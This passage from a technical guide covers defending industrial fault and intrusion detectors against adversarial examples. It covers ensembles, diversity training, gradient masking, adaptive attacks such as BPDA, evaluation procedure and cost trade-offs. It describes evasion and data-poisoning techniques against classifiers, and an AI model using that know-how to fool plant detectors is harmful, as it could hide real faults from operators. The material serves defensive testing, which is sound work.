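| Fixed MLP | 100 | 3,200 | Once, before training |
| Fixed GRU | 100 | 3,200 | Once, before training |
| Held-out transformer | 0 | 0 | After training, on the test runs |
| Total | 300 | 9,600, plus 9,600 clean windows | |

Because the choice is random, the actual counts vary with a standard deviation of about 8 batches, so a source could easily supply from 84 to 116 batches, or roughly 2,700 to 3,700 windows. Engineers who want equal shares can shuffle a list that contains each source 100 times. The 300 batches cover only 19,200 windows, while the benchmark has about 5.6 million time steps, so real training would run much longer in the same proportions.

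FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, which takes one bit to store if the value is not zero. The 1,664 signs for a window take up 208 bytes, and the signs for 5.6 million windows take up about 1.2 gigabytes per source. The engineers can multiply the stored signs by any ε. They should draw a new ε for each window, because the TCN trained on FGSM at a single budget was not protected at smaller ones. They can also set the signs to zero for sensors that the attacker can't reach under the threat model.

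The MLP's loss gradients probably vanish on the windows it classifies most confidently. FGSM would leave those windows unchanged, so many of the 3,200 "adversarial" windows from the MLP would be clean. The engineers can avoid this by computing the gradient from the class scores instead of the loss. Before training starts, they should also check that the examples from both fixed sources fool an ordinary TCN more often than random noise of the same size does.

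All four networks should learn only from the training runs. The transformer is useful as a test only if the engineers don't use its results to choose the range of ε or the number of sources, so they need another model for those decisions. In the final test, they attack the transformer with FGSM, PGD and a momentum-based attack, and feed the resulting adversarial examples to the TCN. They also run white-box attacks on the TCN, against which the ImageNet results suggest it will do much worse.

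The result should be compared with that of PGD training, which is practical for a network as small as the TCN. Tramèr and colleagues developed their method for networks so large that training on strong iterative attacks took too much computation. PGD training with varied budgets protected the TCN against all six of the benchmark's attacks but lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points. Training on examples from fixed source models would be the better choice if it preserved more clean accuracy and gave similar protection against the transformer's examples, and if the plant could rule out an intruder with a copy of the TCN. If the plant can't rule that out, the engineers can use PGD for the third of the batches made by attacking the TCN itself, and keep the stored MLP and GRU examples for the rest.

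## Letting several adversarially trained models decide together

An adversarially trained ensemble runs several models in the plant and combines their outputs into one decision. This differs from ensemble adversarial training, which uses extra models only to train the single model that is deployed. To change the ensemble's decision, an attacker has to make enough of its models err at once, so the ensemble helps only if its models fail on different inputs.

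### When a majority beats one model

Suppose an attack causes each of three models to misclassify 30% of the altered inputs, and the majority decides. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The majority is therefore wrong on 21.6% of the inputs. If all three models fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 30%, and adding the two extra models has no benefit. Over 100 altered inputs, the three models make 90 errors. If exactly two models fail on every input where any model fails, the majority is wrong on 45 inputs, compared with 30 for a single model.

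| How the errors overlap | Majority error |
|---|---|
| Never more than one model wrong | 0% |
| Independent errors | 21.6% |
| All three models wrong together | 30% |
| Always exactly two models wrong | 45% |

Adversarial examples transfer between models, so ensemble members trained in the ordinary way tend to fail on the same inputs. For voting to help, the members must also be right more often than not. If an attack fools each of three independent models 70% of the time, it fools their majority vote 78.4% of the time. Adversarial training therefore has to bring each member's error under attack well below 50% before voting can improve robustness much.

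The 21.6% figure applies to an attacker who makes examples on a different model. An attacker with full access to the ensemble can search for a single change that fools two members at once, and the independence calculation does not estimate how often that search succeeds.

### Voting, averaging and stacking

In majority voting, each member names a class and the most common answer wins. Averaging works with the members' probabilities instead:

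F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_K(x)) / K

Here K is the number of members, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest average. Stacking trains another model on the members' outputs to learn how much weight to give each one.

Voting and averaging can give different results. If three models give "leak" a probability of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and give the rest to "normal", the vote is two to one for a leak. The average is only 0.38, so averaging reports normal operation. If there is a leak, one model's confident error has outweighed two correct but less certain predictions. This matters under attack because PGD tends to produce examples with abnormally high confidence, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out. C&W examples usually lie close to the decision boundary, where averaging can correct them more easily.

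*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) shows the opposite case with an image of a handwritten zero. Majority voting failed under two of six attacks because those two fooled most of the ensemble's members, while a confidence-weighted average failed only under FGSM. One image isn't enough to determine which rule is better, so a plant has to compare them on its own data.

A stacked model needs training data that its members have not seen, or it will give too much weight to a member that has memorised its training records. It also needs adversarial examples, because on clean data alone it learns which member is most accurate in normal operation, and that member may be the easiest to fool.

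For a dangerous fault, engineers can set the alarm to sound if any model detects it. An attacker who wants to hide the fault must then fool all three models, which happens only 2.7% of the time if each fails independently on 30% of altered inputs. But if each model raises a false alarm on 1% of normal windows, again independently, the ensemble does so on about 3%. At one classification a minute, that is 43 false alarms a day instead of 14. It is also easier for an attacker to cause false alarms, because fooling one model is enough.

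Remaining-life models produce numerical estimates, so an ensemble needs a rule for combining them. If three models estimate 40, 42 and 120 cycles, the mean is 67 and the median is 42. With the 60-cycle threshold that Arunkumar and colleagues used, the engine would be classed as safe based on the mean. One manipulated estimate, however extreme, can't move the median outside the range of the other two, but the median fails as a defence if the attacker can manipulate two estimates.

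### Training members to disagree about the wrong answers

Networks that learn from the same data often have similar weaknesses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore trained all members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for giving different probabilities to the wrong classes. Each member should still give the correct class the highest probability.

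Their method, adaptive diversity promotion (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales that list to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

For two members, this equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their lists. It is 0 if both divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, and 1 if they give it to entirely different classes. Training minimises

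l(F₁(x), y) + … + l(F_K(x), y) − α·H(F(x)) − β·log(ED)

H is the entropy of the averaged output, which rises as the probability spreads over more classes. α and β set the strength of the two rewards. The entropy term is needed because members could otherwise give all their probability to the correct class, leaving none to divide among the other classes.

In the fictional paper mill, three members could each assign a leak a probability of 0.7. Under ADP, the first would ideally assign its remaining 0.3 to "normal", the second to "worn pump" and the third to "stuck valve". A change that pushes one member towards its second most probable answer should then be less likely to push the others towards the same wrong answer.

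ADP can't work for a detector that only distinguishes "normal" from "attack". With one wrong class, every member's scaled list is the number 1, so the determinant is always zero. More generally, the ensemble can't have more members than there are wrong classes. The method therefore suits fault diagnosis with many fault types better than most intrusion detection.

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under ten-step PGD with ε = 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ADP ensemble had an accuracy of 30.4%, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Its error on clean images was also slightly lower, at 6.56% compared with 6.78%, although each member on its own was less accurate than it was without ADP. Adding ADP to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack only from 32.8%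 to 36.2%.

### Pulling the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients instead of the outputs. If the loss gradients of two models point the same way, a change that harms one probably harms the other. For members a and b with gradients g_a and g_b, the alignment is

cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖₂ · ‖g_b‖₂)

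They added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the alignment over all pairs:

log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b))

The sum runs over every pair of members, and the most closely aligned pairs contribute most. The researchers considered only transferred attacks. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and network designs, and made adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble of five models. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five networks of the same design, under an iterative attack with momentum and ε = 0.03.

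| Training of the ensemble | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 10.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| FGSM examples from a fixed model | 87.9% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% |

Training on adversarial examples from a fixed model, as in the previous section, protected the model better than the gradient penalty and reduced clean accuracy less. Adding the penalty to this training raised accuracy under attack by another 7.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. An engineer should therefore try adversarial training first and treat the penalty as optional.

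Mixing network designs helped little by itself. An ordinary ensemble of five networks with four different designs scored 10.6% under the same attack, compared with 10.2% for five networks of one design. The attacker used the same mix of designs, so an attacker who doesn't know them might succeed less often.

### Why different gradients are not enough

A gradient describes the loss only near one input. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at a recorded reading and still make the same error a short distance away. *TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, therefore also requires the members to be smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly as the input changes.

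The paper proves an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack fools both of two models, F and G:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (l_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on clean data, and l_min is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label on that data. B limits the size of the gradients, S is the largest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and a small β means a smooth model. The budget ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in this bound, which holds only when the denominator is positive.

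If S falls from 1 to 0, the factor in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71, whereas halving B halves the whole term. In this bound, making the gradients smaller can therefore help more than making them perpendicular. TRS training does both by penalising the absolute value of the gradients' cosine similarity, as well as the largest gradients that a PGD search finds near each training input. The absolute value matters because Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty is lowest when gradients point in opposite directions, which can make members contradict each other.

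Perpendicular gradients may give little protection. If two linear models have perpendicular gradients of equal size, a step halfway between the two directions raises each model's loss at 71% of the maximum rate under an ℓ2 limit. An attacker therefore needs a change only about 1.4 times as large to fool both models as to fool one.

Perpendicular gradients may not protect an ensemble at all under an ℓ∞ limit. If one model uses only temperatures and the other only pressures, their gradients are perpendicular, but an attacker who can shift every sensor by ε can still attack both at full strength. Giving members different sensors does help against an intruder who controls only a few signals.

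### What longer attacks revealed

*TRS* also compares several kinds of ensemble under longer attacks. One of them, DVERGE, uses a form of adversarial training to make its members sensitive to different features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.01 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
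| TRS without smoothness | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Pang and colleagues had reported accuracies of 48.4% and 30.4% for ADP at the two PGD budgets. Their attack took ten steps of ε/10, and similarly short steps also weakened Mode and Hoque's attack on the engine models. In the retest, which used 50 steps, almost all of the apparent protection disappeared. The models in the retest may have been trained slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 30.4% to 0.1%.

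Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against transferred attacks, so the comparison is harsher on them than their claims warrant. But at a larger budget of 0.06, every ensemble except TRS also fell below 6% under transferred attacks, while TRS stayed above 25%.

The row for TRS without smoothness isolates the effect of the gradient penalty. This ensemble looks fairly robust under FGSM but fails completely under PGD. Measuring only the cosine similarity between members, or only their accuracy under FGSM, would not have revealed this failure.

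*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also examined ADP and concluded that it "was not robust". The researchers then chose another ensemble defence to see whether it did better. This defence trains each member on a different yes-or-no question about the classes, so that the combined answers form a code that can tolerate some errors. Its designers had presented almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 as evidence of robustness.

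The later researchers read the same figure as a sign of gradient masking. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier could tell ten classes apart from that. If accuracy stays at 40%, the attack has failed to find errors that must exist. Complicated ensembles give an attack more ways to fail like this, so good results against standard attacks are weak evidence that they are robust.

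### Intrusion detectors trained on several attacks

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, combined adversarially trained classifiers to detect intrusions. Although the title could suggest that the ensemble is used only in training, the classifiers decide together. The three datasets, NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS17, contain ordinary computer-network traffic rather than recordings from a plant.

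They used a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression. They dropped a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier because both had given erratic results in earlier experiments. They made adversarial examples on a small neural network with four methods, trained the classifiers on examples from three of them (JSMA, PGD and the momentum method) and held back FGSM as the "unseen" attack. The table gives accuracy under FGSM.

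| Dataset | Best member, ordinary training | Ensemble, ordinary training | Best member, adversarial training | Ensemble, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 77.8% | 65% | 97% | 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 57.1% | 52% | 77% | 78% |
| CICIDS17 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 94.4% | 99.9% |

Without adversarial training, the ensemble did worse than its nearest-neighbour member on all three datasets, because the attack badly fooled several other members and this worsened the joint decision. After adversarial training, the ensemble beat its best member by 1.6, 1 and 5.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training data rather than from combining the models. On NSL-KDD, the naive Bayes classifier that the researchers had left out scored 98% on its own.

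Haroon and Ali describe making the adversarial records from the test set, so test data may have leaked into the training set and raised these scores. The results on clean data also suggest leakage. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it raised the ensemble's from 80% to 93% on NSL-KDD and from 73% to 85% on UNSW-NB15. On CICIDS17, the ensemble had an F1 score of 0.993 on altered traffic and only 0.84 on clean traffic.

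Using FGSM as the unseen attack also made the test easier, because PGD and the momentum method repeat much the same step and all the examples came from the same kind of surrogate. A harder test would hold out a different type of attack, such as C&W, and generate the examples on a different model.

The adversarially trained ensemble also performed poorly on some types of traffic despite its high accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, it was 78% accurate under attack but had an F1 score of only 0.35. Searching over the ensemble's settings raised the accuracy to 81% but did not improve the F1 score.

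### Smart grids, chargers and machines

Several groups have built ensembles for industrial data. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, review three of them:

| Ensemble | Design | Attacks it faced |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-grid detectors by Elgarhy and colleagues | Majority voting or stacking, with adversarial training and clustering | White-box |
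| An electricity-theft detector | Ensemble trained on smart-meter readings | White-box, grey-box and black-box |
| Industrial intrusion detector by Babadi and colleagues | Random forest, AdaBoost, decision trees and a convolutional network, trained on clean and adversarial data | Two black-box attacks that query the detector |

Elgarhy and colleagues' detectors outperformed the benchmarks in accuracy and resilience, but their evaluation didn't include transferred attacks, so it can't rule out gradient masking. The electricity-theft detector was tested against a wider range of attackers and kept its performance, though Meskini and colleagues warn that its complexity may make it too slow for real-time use. Babadi and colleagues' ensemble reached 98–99% detection accuracy, but only against two attack types.

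Meskini and colleagues tested six detectors on two industrial datasets. One contains usage records from electric-vehicle chargers, and an earlier study had randomly changed 20% of the records to create artificial anomalies. The other comes from a testbed that imitates a clean room for making semiconductors. The attacker had the data but not the target model, so it made adversarial examples on a neural-network surrogate, changing only continuous values and keeping them within their valid ranges. The table shows the share of anomalies detected under the momentum attack.

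| Data and detector | No attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargers, random forest | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Chargers, CatBoost | 92.1% | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Chargers, MLP | 92.7% | 88.6% | 77.6% |
| Clean room, random forest | 95.5% | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| Clean room, CatBoost | 97.8% | 94.0% | 85.1% |
| Clean room, MLP | 58.2% | 56.7% | 56.0% |

Random forests and CatBoost, a gradient-boosting model, are both ensembles of decision trees. On the charger data, both lost more detections than the single neural network. Their trees learn from the same features and records, so a transferred example can fool many of them at once. On the clean-room data, the MLP lost little under attack but detected far fewer anomalies before it. None of these detectors had adversarial training, so the results show only that using many trees does not by itself make a detector robust.

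Gungor and colleagues have worked on stacked models for predictive maintenance, as well as the retrained engine models described earlier. A stacked model can depend too heavily on one member. For example, it might give its most accurate member a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. If an attack raises the first member's estimate to 120 cycles while the others correctly estimate 40 and 42, the result is 104 cycles, worse than the simple mean of 67. Training the stacked model on attacks against each member in turn should reduce this dependence.

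### Choices for a builder

Adding models to an ensemble helps if they fail on different inputs from the existing members. If each model independently fails on 30% of altered inputs, a majority vote is wrong on 21.6% of them with three models and 16.3% with five, but real ensembles seldom improve this much. *ATHENA* (2020) tested ensembles of 2 to 14 members drawn at random from 22 weak defences, which are models that each resist attacks only partly. Under one C&W attack, the error of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles became larger and more diverse. A builder can start with three models, record which altered inputs fool each one, and add another only if it corrects errors that the majority still makes.

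Members can also use different sensors. If each member of a three-model ensemble reads a different controller, an intruder who takes over one controller can change only one vote. In the paper mill, however, only a comparison between the level reading from PLC A and the pressure reading from PLC B exposes the hidden leak, and a member that reads a single controller cannot make that comparison. If the members instead read A and B, A and C, and B and C, an intruder on PLC A can influence two of the three votes. The mill would do better to let the member that reads A and B raise an alarm by itself.

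Training every model in the ensemble on the same adversarial examples saves computation, but it may leave them all with the same weaknesses. Using separate examples, made against each model or with different attacks and perturbation budgets, makes the models more likely to differ. A white-box test should attack the ensemble's combined decision, because testing with examples made against one model may underestimate how much a single perturbation can affect several.

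Voting limits the effect of one model's confident error on the combined decision, while averaging uses more information when the models' confidence is reliable. Stacking needs extra data and adds another model that an attacker can exploit. If the rules perform similarly on validation recordings, voting is easier to explain to an operator. If every model predicts a different fault, the system should report the disagreement rather than choose a fault at random.

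Training three members with ten-step PGD takes about 33 times as much computation as training one ordinary model. Members trained independently can be trained on different computers, but the diversity methods require training them together. With five members, ADP itself raised the time for one pass through the data only from 204 to 227 seconds.

The memory and computing time an ensemble needs in operation depend on its members' designs. The three Tennessee Eastman networks have 3.8 million parameters in total, or about 15 megabytes at four bytes each, and the MLP accounts for 91% of them. If five models take 50 milliseconds each, running them one after another takes a quarter of a second. That is acceptable for the mill's ten-second readings but not for a protective relay that must act within tens of milliseconds. The builder should time the whole ensemble, including input preparation, on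 the plant's own hardware.

A plant that cannot run several models can instead use one small detector to recognise altered inputs. Meskini and colleagues found that training such a detector on a small set of slightly altered examples took little computation and significantly improved detection, including of transferred attacks it had not seen. This detector and the similar ones that Jia and colleagues trained for water plants need testing at several attack budgets.

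## Testing a defended model and deciding whether to use it

A defended model can score well because it is harder to evade, or merely because the test attacks no longer work properly. Engineers have to find out which before they rely on the model, and then decide whether the protection is worth the loss of accuracy in normal operation.

### The test procedure

1. Re-measure clean accuracy on recordings that played no part in training or in choosing the defence. Include the recall for each fault and the false-alarm rate.
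2. Repeat every baseline attack, with new examples made against the defended model.
3. Make examples on held-out models and give them to the defended one.
4. Design attacks around the defence itself.
5. Repeat the strongest attacks within the plant's own constraints.
6. Report the lowest accuracy at each budget, with its uncertainty.

Reusing old examples in step 2 would show only that the model resists attacks on its predecessor. The held-out models in step 3 should differ in design from any model used in training. Step 3 should also include the plant's old, undefended model, because an intruder may have a copy.

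Step 5 applies the limits in the threat model, because standard attacks can produce records that the plant would never accept. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same problem in network security, where attacks designed for continuous data produce records that could never occur. It cites two remedies. FENCE builds the dependencies between features into the gradient search, and another method learns the constraints and moves each adversarial example into the permitted region.

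Step 5 should also include crude forgeries such as frozen or replayed readings, even when they exceed ε. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation.

The lowest accuracy under any single attack can still overstate the model's robustness, because different attacks may fool the model on different windows. Suppose two attacks each fool it on 30 of 100 windows. The model withstands both attacks on 70 windows if the two sets of 30 are identical, but on only 40 if they have no overlap. Engineers should therefore count a window as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

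The uncertainty in step 6 depends on how many independent recordings the test contains. If a model is right on 75% of 1,000 independent windows, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 2.7 percentage points. But windows from the same simulation run resemble one another. If the 1,000 windows come from 20 runs, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about 7 points.

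Results also vary between training runs. Pozdnyakov and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.8985 ± 0.0097 for the undefended TCN. Their combination of FGSM training and 256-level quantisation scored 0.89, so the loss of about one point could be due to chance. They give no such range for the results under attack.

### Attacks that know the defence

According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them only against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then defeated them. It asks for tests with strong adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence. The adaptation depends on how the defence works:

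| Defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| PCA or autoencoder | Compute the gradient through the reduction and the classifier together |
| Quantisation | Replace the gradient of the rounding step with an approximation |
| Distillation | Use the class scores instead of the probabilities |
| Adversarial training | Use more steps, more random starts and other loss functions than in training |
| Ensemble | Attack the combined decision |
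| Detector of altered inputs | Change the prediction while keeping the detector's score below its threshold |

The adaptation matters for quantisation, for example, because rounding leaves FGSM and PGD without a useful gradient. An adaptive attack computes the model's output from the rounded values, but sets the slope of the rounding step to 1 when it computes the gradient. This is a good approximation because, over many levels, the rounded value rises as fast as the reading. NIST calls the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and reports that it bypassed several defences based on masked gradients.

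Arunkumar and colleagues used the turbofan data to measure how much an attacker gains by adapting to the defence. They first used a fixed perturbation that makes healthy engines appear close to failure, then optimised the attack again for each defence, with knowledge of its threshold. The table gives the share of healthy windows that led to an order for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed perturbation | Adapted attack |
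|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| Rejecting uncertain predictions | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Physics clock | 0.6% | 4.6% |

A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a window lies from the clean data, accounting for how the sensors vary together. It looked perfect against the fixed perturbation, but the adapted attack stayed below its threshold and still shifted the estimate by a median of 54.1 cycles. The physics clock, which checks whether an estimate is consistent with the machine's history, was much harder to evade (see "A monitor for maintenance agents" below).

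### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Several patterns in the test results suggest it:

- A black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack at the same budget.
- Random noise does more damage than a gradient attack.
- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.
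- Many inputs hardly move during the attack because their gradients are zero.

A black-box attack that beats every white-box attack is the clearest sign, because the white-box attacks must then have missed errors that exist.

Defensive distillation, one of the defences that Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested, shows most of these signs. A first network, the teacher, produces a probability for every fault, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. A temperature T softens them:

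pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for class i, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. In the usual version, the student also trains at the high temperature but runs at T = 1. Suppose its scores for two classes differ by 300. At T = 100, the exponents differ by 3, so the less likely class has a probability of about 5%. At T = 1, the exponents differ by 300, and that probability falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss also becomes zero.

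Distillation disabled two attacks on the TCN but left the network about as vulnerable as before. At ε = 0.15, the distilled network's accuracy was 0.87 under white-box FGSM and 0.81 under PGD, but only 0.47 under random noise and 0.32 under FGSM on a surrogate. Its accuracy under white-box FGSM also stayed at 0.87 as the budget rose from 0.06 to 0.30. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient-masking technique and warn that other threats remain.

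When engineers see such a pattern, they should attack the class scores directly, add random starts and try attacks that need no gradient, such as the Boundary Attack. According to NIST, recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few enough for a defender to test a few hundred windows on an offline copy of the model.

They can also raise ε until no model could be reliably correct. This test revealed a problem with the ensemble defence, which still had almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

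### Comparing the defences on the chemical plant

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested each defence on the TCN with the six attacks from their baseline. Each minimum below is the lowest of the six accuracies at the given budget. The researchers do not report these minima themselves; they are calculated from tables that list the attacks separately.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Lowest at ε = 0.03 | Lowest at ε = 0.15 | Most harmful attack at ε = 0.15 |
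|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.31 | C&W |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | All four white-box attacks |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | FGSM on a surrogate |
| FGSM training with quantisation | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.48 | PGD |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 | FGSM |
| Distillation | Not given | 0.46 | 0.32 | FGSM on a surrogate, C&W |
| Gradient regularisation | Not given | 0.75 | 0.22 | C&W |

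PGD adversarial training is the strongest defence at ε = 0.15 and shows none of the signs of gradient masking. The autoencoder comes second, but the surrogate attack lowered its accuracy to 0.66, while the strongest white-box attack lowered it only to 0.70. A better white-box attack would therefore probably lower it below 0.66.

The figure for quantisation is also likely too high. FGSM lowered accuracy to 0.39, while C&W and DeepFool, which are normally stronger, left it at 0.77 and 0.82. The rounding probably disrupted those two attacks, and none of the six attacks was adapted to it.

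Gradient regularisation works differently. During training, it moves each input a small distance h in the direction that raises the loss and penalises any change in the output:

L = l(f(x), y) + λ · ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² / (h²n)

Here z is the shifted input, n is a scaling constant and h is 0.001. The penalty makes the model smooth close to each training window. It protected the TCN at ε = 0.03, where the model's lowest accuracy was 0.75. At ε = 0.15, C&W reduced accuracy to 0.22, lower than with no defence. An attack that shifts all 1,664 values by 0.15 moves the window an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, about 6,000 times as far as the training step, and the penalty does little to constrain the model's behaviour that far away.

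Regularisation also kept accuracy at 0.78 under random noise of 0.15, where the undefended network scored 0.47. If the models had been tested only with noise, regularisation and the combination would have looked like the joint best defences in the table.

The ranking is mostly the same on the other two networks. At ε = 0.15, PGD training had a minimum of 0.75 on both the MLP and the GRU, and the autoencoder came second with 0.63 and 0.67. The combination scored 0.48 and 0.45. On the GRU, quantisation alone did slightly better than the combination, at 0.50.

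### Is the combination the better choice?

Pozdnyakov and colleagues favour combining FGSM training with quantisation because it protects against most attacks with little loss of clean accuracy. If every attack counts equally, they have a good case. At ε = 0.15, the combination averages 0.72 accuracy over the six attacks, compared with 0.75 for PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 12 points higher.

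However, an attacker with access to the whole model can choose PGD rather than pick an attack at random, and PGD reduces the combination to 0.48. The paper acknowledges this weakness at large budgets, but it already appears at ε = 0.06.

The combination is more attractive if the threat model excludes a white-box attacker. It scored 0.74 under FGSM on a surrogate at ε = 0.15, close to the 0.76 of PGD training. But an attacker with a surrogate can also run PGD on it, which the benchmark did not test.

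Average accuracy over a year would also favour the combination in most plants. If a share a of all windows is under PGD attack at ε = 0.15, the two defences have equal overall accuracy when

0.89 · (1 − a) + 0.48 · a = 0.77 · (1 − a) + 0.75 · a

This gives a = 0.31, so the PGD-trained model is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than 31% of the windows. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and an intruder would alter the few windows in which an error does the most damage. The decision therefore has to include how much damage each error does.

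The benchmark describes no attack adapted to a particular defence, so all the minima could be too high. Its other limits also apply here: the attacks could change every sensor, and accuracy alone does not show how many faults the models labelled as normal.

The researchers also chose each defence's settings based on how the TCN performed under the same six attacks, which may have made the TCN's results slightly too favourable. Since PGD training did equally well on the other two networks, the effect on its result is probably small.

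### Weighing accuracy against attacks

A defence lowers a model's accuracy on clean inputs every day but helps only during an attack. To weigh the loss against the benefit, engineers can convert the lost accuracy into extra missed faults and false alarms per year.

A fictional plant has 40 real faults a year, and its model makes a decision every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. The example uses the costs assumed by Arunkumar and colleagues: $50,000 for a missed failure, $200 for needless maintenance and $45 for half an hour of a planner's time. A false alarm that leads to needless work therefore costs $245. The error rates are invented.

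| Per year | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults missed | 5% | 8% |
| Missed faults | 2 | 3.2 |
| Cost of missed faults | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False alarms | 53 | 105 |
| Cost of false alarms | $12,900 | $25,800 |
| Total | $112,900 | $185,800 |

Without any attacks, the defence costs the plant an extra $72,900 a year. Now suppose that an attack that succeeds in hiding a fault causes $2 million of damage. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against the undefended model and 30% of the time against the defended one, the defence saves an average of 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million, per attempt. The number of attempts per year at which it pays for itself is

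extra yearly cost / (damage × reduction in success rate) = 72,900 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.06

This break-even rate is about one attempt in 16 years. It is more useful than a guess at the total benefit because the real frequency of attacks is unknown, and the managers need only judge whether attempts are likely to be more or less frequent. They should count only attempts by intruders who could alter the model's inputs, because the defence doesn't help against anyone else.

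The break-even rate depends heavily on the test results. If an adaptive attack raises the success rate against the defended model from 30% to 60%, the saving halves and the break-even rate doubles to one attempt in eight years. If the defence instead makes the model miss another 13% of faults, the plant misses 5.2 more faults a year. The extra cost is then $272,900, and the defence pays for itself only if attempts happen at least once every 4.4 years. Counting the TCN's whole 13-point loss under PGD training as missed faults would be pessimistic, since part of the loss could be confusion between faults.

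Running both models instead of choosing one, and investigating every disagreement, would be too much work for a plant if the models disagreed as often as on the benchmark. With clean accuracies of 0.90 and 0.77, they would disagree on at least 13% of the benchmark's windows, or about 19 of 144 decisions a day. The rate might be lower in a real plant, where most windows are normal.

### Retraining when the process changes

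Industrial processes drift as equipment wears, suppliers change and operators alter the settings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers the use of AI in the equipment and software that control physical processes. It warns that models may lose accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data, and advises owners to update and validate their models regularly.

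Each retraining changes the model's decision boundary, so earlier test results no longer apply. The engineers have to generate new adversarial examples and repeat the tests, at least with the attacks that previously did the most damage. They should also convert ε into physical units again. If the standard deviation of a thermometer's readings has risen from 2 °C to 3 °C, an ε of 0.1 now allows a shift of 0.3 °C instead of 0.2 °C.

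Retraining gives an attacker another way to compromise a model. NIST notes that plants often retrain their attack detectors on data collected during operation. An intruder who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals in that data can poison the detector, and training against evasion doesn't prevent this.

Engineers should compare new recordings with maintenance records and independent measurements before adding them to the training data. They can also keep a fixed set of trusted recordings of real faults and test every new version of the model on it. If a new version misses a fault that the old one recognised, they should find out why before installing it. A slow change in a single sensor that no other measurement confirms needs particular attention, since a failing instrument or an intruder could be causing it.

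### Safeguards outside the model

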